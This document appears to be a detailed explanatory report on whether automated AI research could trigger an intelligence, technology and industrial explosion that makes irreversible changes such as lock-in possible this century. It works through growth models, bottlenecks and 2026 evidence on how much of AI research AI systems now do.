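# Whether a rapid speedup in technological progress could make irreversible changes to the world possible this century

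## What is the claim, and what would count as an irreversible change?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write much of the code and run some of the experiments used to build better AI systems. Some researchers expect AI to take over most of this work. They argue that AI would then improve much faster, and that large numbers of AI systems doing research would speed up the rest of science and technology too, so that decades of progress could happen in a few years. A further claim, which depends on the first, is that this speedup would make possible, during this century, changes to the world that nobody could later undo. Possible examples are human extinction, a world government that never loses power, and a division of outer space among whichever groups arrive first.

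The argument runs in six steps:

1. AI systems come to do most AI research.
2. This makes AI progress much faster.
3. Abundant AI researchers speed up other fields of technology.
4. Physical industry expands, as machines take over the work of building machines.
5. The new technologies permit changes that nobody can undo.
6. Someone makes such a change on purpose, or causes one by accident.

People made irreversible changes long before computers, mostly by hunting animals to extinction, so the claim must be that the speedup would add new kinds of irreversible change, or bring forward by decades some that would otherwise happen after 2100. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect the speedup to force many "hard-to-reverse decisions, in rapid succession".

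The fifth step concerns what would be feasible, and only the last concerns what anyone does. Something can be feasible for a long time without being likely. Nuclear-armed governments could have started a nuclear war on any day since the 1950s, and none has. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) say that *AGI and Lock-in*, their analysis of how long AI-run institutions could last, is mostly about feasibility. They allow that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goals the builders could not later change. Whether an irreversible change would be bad is a separate question, and some would be very good.

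### From Turing to the present argument

The idea that AI systems would one day design ever-better successors is about as old as computer science. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite a 1951 text by Alan Turing as one of the idea's early sources. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good named the idea and set it out as an argument.

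In a passage quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. Ord points out that the argument relies on a repetition Good did not spell out, in which the first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at building than its predecessor.

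Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His premises support the conclusion that an ultraintelligent machine could build a better one, but they don't establish how much better it would be or how long each round would take. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how the process could fizzle out. A first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, which finds only a 1.5-fold gain, and the gains keep shrinking. If the gain halves in every round (100%, 50%, 25%), performance keeps improving but never reaches five times its starting level.

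Good wrote about how clever one machine could be. The recent argument relies more on how many machines there could be. A company that has trained one capable system can run many copies of it, so the total amount of thinking can grow even if each copy remains only as capable as a competent human. Ord notes that much of the recent modelling tracks efficiency in this way, and that "labour explosion" would be a more precise name for what it describes. He regards such models as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

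By September 2026 the argument had support from inside the industry. The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They judge that preliminary and sometimes mixed evidence suggests an intelligence explosion is possible. But *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that many researchers reject the notion, and adds that AI has a reputation for failing to deliver on massive promises.

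### Three explosions

Much of the discussion assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that skilled people do, but definitions vary. MacAskill and Moorhouse require performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman require AI that no individual human could beat at any task, on either quality or price. Price matters because a system that matched a good chemist but cost fifty times her salary to run could meet the looser standard, yet be too expensive to greatly expand the world's research workforce.

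*Research effort* is the total research-relevant thinking that people and AI systems do, counted in human-researcher equivalents. A group of AI systems that contributes as much as a thousand human researchers working remotely adds a thousand to the total. The unit is informal, and a headcount doesn't show differences in quality. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that in some fields an exceptional researcher can be hundreds of times more productive than colleagues with a similar brain and education.

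With those two terms in place, the three explosions are easy to state.

An *intelligence explosion* is an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. A *software intelligence explosion* is one driven only by better algorithms, data and code, with no growth in computing hardware. Chan and colleagues focus on the software version because of its speed. A company can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

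A *technology explosion* is a large, sustained rise in the pace of technological progress in general, such as a century's worth of progress in a decade. It includes progress in medicine, materials, energy and weapons as well as computing.

An *industrial explosion* is a large and sustained rise in the growth rate of physical production that occurs once machines can build more machines with little human labour. At present, a firm that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to operate them, and the extra machines add little. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that capable robots would remove this limit because they could build the factories, power plants and further robots that growth requires.

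One of these events could happen without the others. AI software might improve enormously in a year while clinical trials take as long as they ever did. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI systems superior to humans in general might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. The serious question about an "explosion" is how far growth would go before it levelled off. Some of the equations contain infinities, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes them literally.

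### What "a century in a decade" measures

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "technological progress" very broadly, to cover new technologies, feats of engineering, scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances. To illustrate a tenfold speedup, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, the first atomic bomb test comes around 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929.

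Nobody has a common scale for adding up penicillin, the transistor and quantum theory, so MacAskill and Moorhouse base their calculation on total factor productivity, which measures how much output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In their baseline, the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and productivity by 1.25% a year. Over a hundred years, 1.25% annual growth multiplies productivity by about 3.5 (1.0125 to the power of 100). To fit a century of progress into a decade, productivity would have to grow by the same factor in ten years, or roughly 13% a year.

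Productivity figures are only a loose measure of technological progress, because they count inventions only insofar as they raise output. The atomic bomb did not make any factory more productive, yet few inventions have done more to put irreversible change within human power. Productivity figures are therefore a poor guide to the dangers of the next century's inventions, and to their benefits outside the market.

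The figure is also an average over fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a century's worth of progress could arrive with no progress in medicine or high-energy physics, if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation advanced fast enough. This helps their case for a technology explosion, since fast fields can make up for a slow one, but it weakens the inference from a technology explosion to any particular irreversible change. Such changes depend on which technologies arrive, and a century of progress in pure mathematics, for example, would not be enough to send a factory to an asteroid.

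The baseline for a century of progress assumes that the supply of researchers keeps growing at its historical rate of 4% a year. World population growth has dropped to about 1% a year and is still declining, so without AI the next hundred years might bring less progress than the baseline assumes. The phrase works best as a rough statement that progress would be around ten times faster than in recent decades, averaged over everything.

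### Which steps the argument can do without

Several of the six steps aren't needed for at least some of the changes in question. This makes the argument less fragile than it looks, because doubt about a step adds to doubt about the whole only when that step is needed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case leaves out the self-improvement loop, which most critics attack first. In this case, AI comes to match humanity's total research effort, but training runs have stopped growing for lack of electrical power. The efficiency of AI systems still rises 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power available to run them still doubles each year. Together, these give a fivefold annual rise in AI research effort, or about ten million-fold over a decade. In their simple model, a century of progress in that decade requires a rise of only about 600-fold. They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold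 to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and the conservative case still exceeds it by a factor of a thousand.

So their argument does not require the loop, but it still relies on parts of the first three steps. AI must reach parity with human researchers across science, and more thinking must be able to make up for a shortage of experiments. The allowance for experiments is an assumption, and if some experiments cannot go faster, even a very large amount of extra thinking may not help.

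Industrial expansion is unnecessary for a different reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a technology explosion alone would raise most of the dangers they list. For example, someone could make an engineered pathogen in an existing laboratory. Other dangers do depend on industrial growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a nuclear arsenal orders of magnitude larger than today's would make a catastrophic nuclear winter much more likely, but building one would require a correspondingly larger industrial base.

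Some irreversible changes would not require a general speedup of technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume AI of roughly human level and consider superhuman intelligence unimportant to their case. On their account, AGI is the main technology that makes near-permanent institutions feasible, and the argument would hold even if AGI arrived slowly. Loss of human control over AI systems, one of the risks that Chan and colleagues discuss, also requires no advance in rocketry or biology. In its shortest form, the argument has three parts: AI can do most cognitive work, this permits some change that nobody can undo, and someone or something brings the change about. Versions that include a general speedup add more kinds of change and an earlier date.

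### Three forms of irreversibility

In this report, a change is irreversible if nobody will undo it. Undoing it may be physically impossible or cost too much, or those in power may not want to undo it.

Extinction is an example of physical irreversibility. Once the last members of a species have died, and if nobody has kept their cells or DNA, the information needed to rebuild the species no longer exists. No later civilisation can recover it, however rich or intelligent. Where DNA does survive, the loss may not be permanent, because better biotechnology might one day make it possible, though expensive, to bring the species back. Faster technological progress could therefore make some past changes reversible, as well as causing new irreversible ones.

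The discovery of how to build nuclear weapons is irreversible in practice, though the weapons themselves can be dismantled, as South Africa did with its entire arsenal around 1990. To remove the knowledge, governments would have to find and destroy every copy of the relevant documents, outlive or silence every trained specialist, and stop all later physicists from working it out again. This is physically possible, but so difficult that nobody will try.

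Political irreversibility is the least familiar form. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill published by the research organisation Forethought, considers a dictatorship in a world where people can choose the preferences of the beings they create. Its inhabitants would sincerely support their leader because their makers had designed them to. Such a regime would need no barrier against reform, because the rulers would never want to change the constitution, even though they could do so at any time.

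Damage to the ozone layer, by contrast, was global and long-lasting but reversible. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, thinned the layer badly. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase these chemicals out, and the layer is now recovering, though full recovery will take decades more. It can recover because natural processes restore ozone once the chemicals decline, industry found affordable substitutes, and the governments that could act chose to. If any of these conditions had been missing, the thinning might have been permanent for practical purposes.

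An irreversible change can be good. Health workers wiped out smallpox, one of the worst diseases in history, and the World Health Assembly declared it eradicated in 1980. Almost everyone hopes the change lasts for ever. It looks like an extinction, but it is a different form of change, because two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold the virus. Smallpox stays out of circulation because the people who could release it do not want to. If building viruses from published genetic sequences became cheap, many more people would be able to undo the eradication.

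Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a permanent guarantee of some basic human rights might be worth having, and that some stability may even be necessary to prevent bad values from ever becoming permanent. They have in mind an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

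In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord uses "lock-in" for cases where key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this definition because it depends on saying who has which options. Suppose that engineers build an AI system to enforce a constitution and give it a settled aversion to amending that constitution. The system is physically able to make an amendment, but there is no clear answer to whether amendment is "possible" for it.

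Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in in terms of uncertainty. A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if, before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run, and afterwards a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability. Because an ordinary person may be uncertain simply out of ignorance, they imagine an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours. For this observer, only effectively unpredictable things, such as the weather or the exact DNA of future people, remain random.

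Human extinction is a lock-in event under this definition. So is a case in which many independent groups send colonists into space in different directions and can never again coordinate as a whole. The colonists' laws, languages and values may keep changing forever, but the case still counts because their inability to make a common decision that binds them all is permanent.

MacAskill adopts this account for a related reason. He argues that emphasizing states society *cannot* leave misses some of the central cases, in which powerful people shape society a certain way and go on doing so indefinitely, even though they could change their minds. The difference hardly matters for forecasting the next million years, since society stays as it is either way, but it matters a good deal for preventing a bad outcome. The remedy for a state with no exit is to avoid entering it or to keep an exit open.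 An open exit is useless if the rulers never want to leave, so the remedy in that case has to concern who gains power and whether anything can still persuade them.

The reason a society stays the same also matters for judging the outcome. Its founders might have made a rash choice and then prevented anyone from reconsidering it, or its members might have reflected for centuries and kept reaching the same view while remaining willing to listen. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that their definition does not distinguish between these cases.

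Because of such difficulties, MacAskill prefers the term *persistent path-dependence*, which applies to an effect that meets three conditions. The effect could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently. It can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that lifetime is long. And it predictably changes the expected value of the future, even the very distant future.

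These conditions exclude many irreversible changes. The knowledge of nuclear weapons arguably fails the contingency condition, because once physicists understood fission, some government was likely to build a bomb eventually. The extinction of an obscure beetle is permanent and may have been bad luck, but nobody can say that it makes the far future better or worse. The conditions also include cases in which nothing stays fixed. MacAskill gives the example of whether the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after the creation of AI far more capable than humans. Either country might change its system of government many times afterwards, but the value of the long-run future could still depend on which one became dominant.

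As MacAskill acknowledges, no sharp line separates lock-in from ordinary historical influence, because nobody has said how much uncertainty counts as "notable" or how large a reduction counts as "significant". Lock-in is therefore a matter of degree, and anyone who claims that an event this century would lock in the future needs to explain how much it would narrow the range of outcomes.

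## How could automated AI research speed itself up?

Feedback loops, in which today's output becomes part of tomorrow's input, are common. Engineers have used computers to design better computer chips for decades without setting off an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that most technologies arguably have feedback effects, but it reserves the term *self-sustaining acceleration* for AI progress that keeps speeding up even when nothing outside the loop, such as human labour or computing power for training, is growing. A software intelligence explosion requires self-sustaining acceleration. Each improvement in AI adds to the research effort but also leaves fewer easy improvements to find, and whether automated research would produce self-sustaining acceleration depends on which effect is stronger.

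### An equation for the growth of ideas

Many recent models of this race start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological growth in general:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. In models of AI research it usually stands for the efficiency of AI software, so doubling A doubles the AI work a given computer can do. The left-hand side is the rate at which A rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ · L^λ · A^(−β). This is the natural measure of pace because it determines how long the next doubling takes.

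The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress. In practice, some of them work on the same idea without knowing it, and all of them spend time coordinating, so Jones took λ to be at most 1. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.6, or about 1.52.

The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. With β = 0.4 and a workforce of fixed size, every doubling of A cuts the pace by about 24%.

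A fixed workforce would therefore make slower and slower progress. Jones argues that technology has kept growing because the number of researchers has grown too. If research effort grows at a constant rate, technology settles at the growth rate where the increase in effort offsets the slowdown. At that point, β times the growth rate of technology equals λ times the growth rate of research effort, so each doubling of research effort brings λ/β doublings of technology. This ratio is the returns to research effort, r. Under steady growth, current effort and cumulative effort double equally often, so r is the same for both.

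### AI systems in place of researchers

Suppose now that AI systems do all of the research. The research labour available to a company is then its computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its software, so L = C · A. Computer scientists such as Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec made this substitution decades ago. Ord shows what it does to Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate becomes δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). In a software intelligence explosion the hardware does not grow, so C stays fixed, and the growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. Each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the pace by 2^λ, but also makes the next idea harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, analyse the prospects for an explosion mainly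 by comparing these two effects.

Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β, while Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β. The two quantities pass 1 at the same point but are otherwise different, so p will stand for Ord's exponent here. If p is 1, A grows exponentially. If p is between 0 and 1, A grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. If p is above 1, A goes to infinity at a finite date.

Suppose a company's software efficiency is tripling each year when AI takes over its research, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency raises the pace by about 15%, because 1.52 × 0.76 is roughly 1.15. The pace reaches ten times its starting value when A^0.2 = 10, so efficiency has to improve 100,000-fold. This takes (1 − 1/10) ÷ (0.2 × 1.10), or about 4.1 years, where 1.10 is the natural logarithm of 3 and converts annual tripling into a continuous rate. Less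 than six months later, the equation gives infinite efficiency, so it must have stopped being accurate by then.

With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, r is 0.8 and each doubling lowers the pace by about 7%. The pace halves once efficiency has improved 1,024-fold, which takes 9.1 years. Steady tripling would have improved it about 22,000-fold in the same time. The exponents in the two cases differ by only 0.2 and 0.1, but that is enough to make progress slow down at this company while it accelerates toward an explosion at the other.

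### The jump at the handover

Both cases start with AI researchers working at the pace people had set. Eth and Davidson instead expect a large initial jump in speed. They argue that soon after AI can do all of the research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would already be much faster, whether or not it then accelerated further.

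Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this workforce. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, where a token is a word or a piece of one. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they allow for the estimate being about ten times too high or too low. It also assumes that an expert-level AI system would cost no more to run than today's systems. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, so even the low end, 2 million, would be very roughly a thousand times as many.

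A thousandfold rise in L has a large effect even in the unfavourable case. With λ = 0.4, it multiplies the pace of progress by about 16. If β is 0.5, the pace then halves within seven months, but takes about eight and a half years to return to its level before the handover. By then, according to the equation, efficiency would have risen a trillionfold, though real software would probably reach its limits well before that. An r below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration but still allows a burst of progress large enough to compress many years into one. Whether such a burst would happen depends on whether a thousand times more thinking amounts to a thousand times more research.

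### Why one calculation gives a year and a half

Chan and colleagues reach a tenfold pace in about a year and a half, compared with four years in the accelerating case above, and they do so without assuming any jump at the handover. Their supplementary material uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. These are averages of the central estimates for three areas of AI research in Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. They also assume that efficiency is already doubling every 4.5 months, which is more than sixfold a year. Each doubling then raises the pace by 31%, so the next one takes only 76% as long. Nine doublings take about 17 months and raise the pace slightly more than tenfold. (Solving the equation exactly, from the same starting rate, gives about 15 months.)

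The faster start explains less than half of the difference. The rest comes from the gap between λ and β, which is 0.39 instead of 0.2, so reaching a tenfold pace takes 8.5 doublings instead of nearly 17. This happens even though r is lower in the faster calculation, at 1.39 against 1.5. The ratio of λ to β, which is r, determines whether the loop accelerates, but the difference between them determines how sharply, so a forecast needs both. If r stayed at 1.39 and λ were 0.6, β would be about 0.43, and reaching a tenfold pace would take nearly three years even from the faster start.

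The estimate of λ is also strange. Jones's λ measures duplicated effort and should be no higher than 1, but a value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. Research may have some economies of scale, but growth in computing power seems a more likely explanation. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly during the years the data cover, so the estimates may credit software research with gains that came from, or depended on, that growth. With hardware held fixed, those gains would disappear and r would be lower. Ho and Whitfill themselves consider the data weak and the models misspecified. The estimate of a year and a half assumes these numbers and no other bottlenecks, as Chan and colleagues state.

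### Each turn of the loop takes time

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, with every small gain in efficiency feeding straight back into research. But a company has to design, train and test an improved system before that system can contribute. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the *generation time*, by analogy with epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, and shows that including it changes the mathematics.

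He proves a theorem about loops that proceed in separate turns. Growth reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the turns shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, and the gains add up without limit. The condition on gains is easy to meet, since adding the same fixed amount on every turn is enough. The condition on time is strict, and no amount of progress per turn can make up for missing it.

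Solomonoff's model from 1985 meets both conditions. It supposes that AI researchers run on the chips they are improving. Each time computer speed doubles, the researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third takes half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then happen in less than 4 years.

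If no turn can take less than a month, the first five turns still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 46.5 months in total. The sixth takes a month instead of about three weeks, and every later turn also takes a month. After four years, when the original series reaches infinity, computers are 64 times faster than at the start. Their speed then doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold a year. The minimum prevents infinite speed, but progress still becomes 24 times faster than it was at the start. A three-month minimum would limit that speedup to eightfold.

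Generation times can also shrink towards zero too slowly for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. If successive generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit. More than 12,000 generations would still fit into the first ten years.

Even if each turn of the loop takes some minimum time, growth can still be faster than exponential, because each turn might achieve more than the one before. If every turn takes a month and squares the previous level of efficiency, a starting level of 2 becomes 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 within four months. Ord concludes that when a loop runs in turns and has increasing returns, growth is normally faster than exponential but finite at every date. He therefore warns against reading too much into rising growth rates. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the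 next and 30% the month after, the acceleration would be alarming, but it would not be evidence that the measure was going to become infinite at some particular date.

Whether a loop with a minimum time per turn could produce an intelligence explosion depends largely on the definition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines an intelligence explosion as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which by Ord's theorem requires generation times that shrink toward zero. Chan and colleagues require only that years of advances fit into months or less, which such a loop could achieve if each turn brought a large enough gain. They note that training runs can currently take three months or more. To reach ten times a starting pace of threefold growth a year, a loop with three-month turns would need a 16-fold gain in efficiency per turn, or about 100-fold to reach ten times Chan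 and colleagues' own faster starting pace.

Eth and Davidson think each round of AI improvement could take less time than the last. Better training algorithms reach a given level of performance with less computation, so AI systems that improve the algorithms also shorten the next training run. A company can also keep improving a model after its main training run instead of starting again. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time between generations can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops in AI progress take seconds, such as redesigning the software tools around a model. Finding a better way of training takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The quickest loops involve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, and they would probably run out of improvements unless the slower parts advanced too.

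Ord finds it plausible that progress would start as an exponential at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI shortens the generation time, and settle into a much faster exponential once the generation time stops falling. It would eventually level off as the possible improvements run out. This could happen far below the limits of intelligence itself, for example because neural networks can only do so much with a given amount of computing power, or because no available data contain the information needed to learn certain skills. The equation with p above 1 could describe the accelerating phase well but be useless for predicting where progress ends.

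### When more thinking is not enough

With L = C · A, thinking is the only input to research that grows. But AI researchers also run experiments, which need their own computing power. In economics, the *elasticity of substitution*, usually written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is high, a laboratory that can run few experiments can compensate with more thinking. But if σ is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output, however abundant the other becomes.

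Suppose that research output depends on thinking (T) and experiments (E), with equal weights and σ = 0.5. The standard formula then reduces to:

output = 2 · T · E / (T + E)

If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. With the other input fixed, ten times as much thinking raises output to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. No amount of thinking would raise it past 2. A company in this position could have a billion brilliant AI researchers and still do less than twice as much research as before, because most of them would be waiting for results.

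The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. With equal weights, unlimited thinking multiplies output by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 4 when σ is two-thirds, 16 when it is 0.8 and 512 when it is 0.9. There is no ceiling when σ is 1. Any ceiling eventually ends self-sustaining acceleration, because ideas keep getting harder to find after research output has stopped rising. A ceiling of 2 would end it almost immediately, but a ceiling of 512 might allow years of very fast progress first.

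These figures are based on a fixed number of experiments, an assumption that Eth and Davidson dispute. Better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same hardware could run more experiments as the software improved. E would then grow along with A, and the ceiling would keep rising. But experiments may have to grow too. If researchers can learn something useful only from experiments whose size keeps up with that of the largest training runs, then efficiency gains make both effectively larger and, as Chan and colleagues note, the bottleneck remains. Much therefore depends on whether lessons from small models carry over to large ones. Researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases, and AI systems might learn to do it better, but a small experiment would not reveal a discovery that only works at large scale.

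### Doing more tasks, or doing tasks more cheaply

Another weakness of the simple model is that it treats many mediocre researchers as equivalent to a few excellent ones. Tadepalli points out that, under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, and builds a model that separates what an AI system can do from how cheaply it does it.

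He divides AI research into many tasks that complement one another, with σ below 1. The number of human researchers and the amount of computing power for running AI systems are fixed. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is the amount of work that each unit of computing power does on those tasks. Both increase as software improves.

Efficiency gains alone cannot speed up research indefinitely, because people still have to do some of the tasks. Even if AI needed no resources to do its share of the work, total research output could not exceed that of the unaided human workforce multiplied by (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where α is the share of tasks AI can do. At σ = 0.5, this ceiling is 4 times the unaided output when AI can do half of the tasks, 100 times when it can do 90%, and 10,000 times when it can do 99%. Even with half of the tasks automated, the ceiling is higher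 than the twofold one in the previous example, because people can move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. It rises only if AI learns to do new tasks, not if AI becomes more efficient at those it can already do.

Capability gains alone cannot keep research accelerating. When AI learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same computing power over more of them. Eventually it has no more AI labour to spread, and total research is limited by the combined labour of people and machines. Efficiency gains enlarge the AI workforce, so Tadepalli compares them to population growth. Without them, the number of AI researchers stays fixed while ideas get harder to find, so progress slows as it would with a fixed number of human researchers.

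Each kind of progress therefore has its own version of r. Efficiency returns are the number of times the AI workforce doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles for the same doubling of effort. Tadepalli proves that within his model an explosion occurs if and only if both are above 1, so high returns of one kind cannot make up for low returns of the other.

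In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen even though α, the automated share of research tasks, never reaches 1, provided the share left to humans shrinks fast enough. This helps answer a critic who might object that Eth and Davidson start from AI that can do all of AI research, when some human task will always remain. Under Tadepalli's model, whether the remaining tasks prevent an explosion depends on the speed of automation, which researchers can observe before automation is complete.

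Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns at 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, and capability returns at 3.45. The first figure is the ratio of growth in AI efficiency on fixed tasks, which has been about 2.5-fold a year, to growth in research staff at leading companies, which has been about 2.4-fold a year. In simulations that vary the inputs across the range of published evidence, both returns exceed 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect noisy data about past AI development. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, since it has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations.

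The capability figure relies on stronger assumptions than the efficiency figure. No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli ranks tasks by how long they take a human expert. He assumes that an AI system with a given time horizon can do every task shorter than that and no longer ones. METR, an evaluation organisation, measures this horizon as the length of task that a system completes half of the time. Tadepalli infers from the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. If some short tasks are hard to automate, such as judging in five minutes which of two research directions is worth a year's computing budget, then capability is growing more slowly than the horizon suggests. Ord similarly notes that a system could have an unlimited time horizon on routine computer tasks and still lack creativity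 or the ability to keep learning.

Two other simplifications limit the model's conclusion. The model treats higher quality on a single task as interchangeable with lower cost, so the objection about Radford and the students still applies on a smaller scale, as Tadepalli acknowledges. It also uses computing power only to run AI researchers, not for experiments or training, so software that met both conditions could still stall because of the bottlenecks described earlier.

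### Software and hardware together

All the models above hold hardware fixed, which makes an explosion harder to achieve. AI researchers could work on chips as well as software, and the two kinds of progress would reinforce each other because research labour depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. Suppose each doubling of research effort produces 0.6 of a doubling in software efficiency and 0.6 of a doubling in chip performance. Neither loop could sustain itself alone, but in this simple case the two values of r add, so together they produce 1.2 doublings of research labour for each doubling of effort, which is enough for growth to accelerate.

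Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) generalize the idea in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Their model has a technological loop, in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation matched to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research plus 5% automation in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't change the result if automation advances fast enough, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion about capability.

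The 5% figure is striking because it suggests that software research might not need an r above 1 of its own if it received a little help from the rest of the economy. The six-year figure deserves more caution. By Ord's theorem, no loop can reach a singularity if its generation time can't fall below some minimum above zero, and hardware loops have long generation times. The simulation is better evidence that growth could accelerate for some time than that it would become unlimited by a particular date.

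Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops would sustain accelerating progress: about 50% for better software alone, about 65% for better chip technology alone, and about 80% for producing more chips. These are the authors' judgements, and they assume AI research has already been automated. The slower loops have the higher odds. If software progress stopped accelerating, the AI researchers it had produced could still turn to chip design and manufacturing, and progress might accelerate again at a rate that depends largely on the speed of construction.

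## Is AI research speeding itself up, and would the speedup last?

During 2026, AI companies began to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In November METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, examined one company's internal data and estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. These figures are evidence on whether AI has started to speed up its own development. A software intelligence explosion would also require the acceleration to continue after a company stopped adding people and computers. That is harder to find out, and published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for it.

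### How much of the research AI does

AI's contribution to research is easiest to measure in computer code. Chan and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. But writing code is only part of research. If it takes up a third of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, she can finish at most 1.5 times as much work, because the other two-thirds takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic has already encountered this limit, and human code review is now the bottleneck.

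The volume of code is an even worse guide. The Decoder reports that code output at Anthropic has risen eightfold, but that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. It also reports that the median estimate in a staff survey was fourfold.

Surveys have problems too. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had actually made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, but people may still be poor judges of how much they help. METR (2026) raised the issue again in a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which used a staff survey as evidence. METR recommended a bigger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one in its summary.

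Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, rates research tasks of all kinds on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as AI doing large portions of a task under close human direction, and AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", as AI completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

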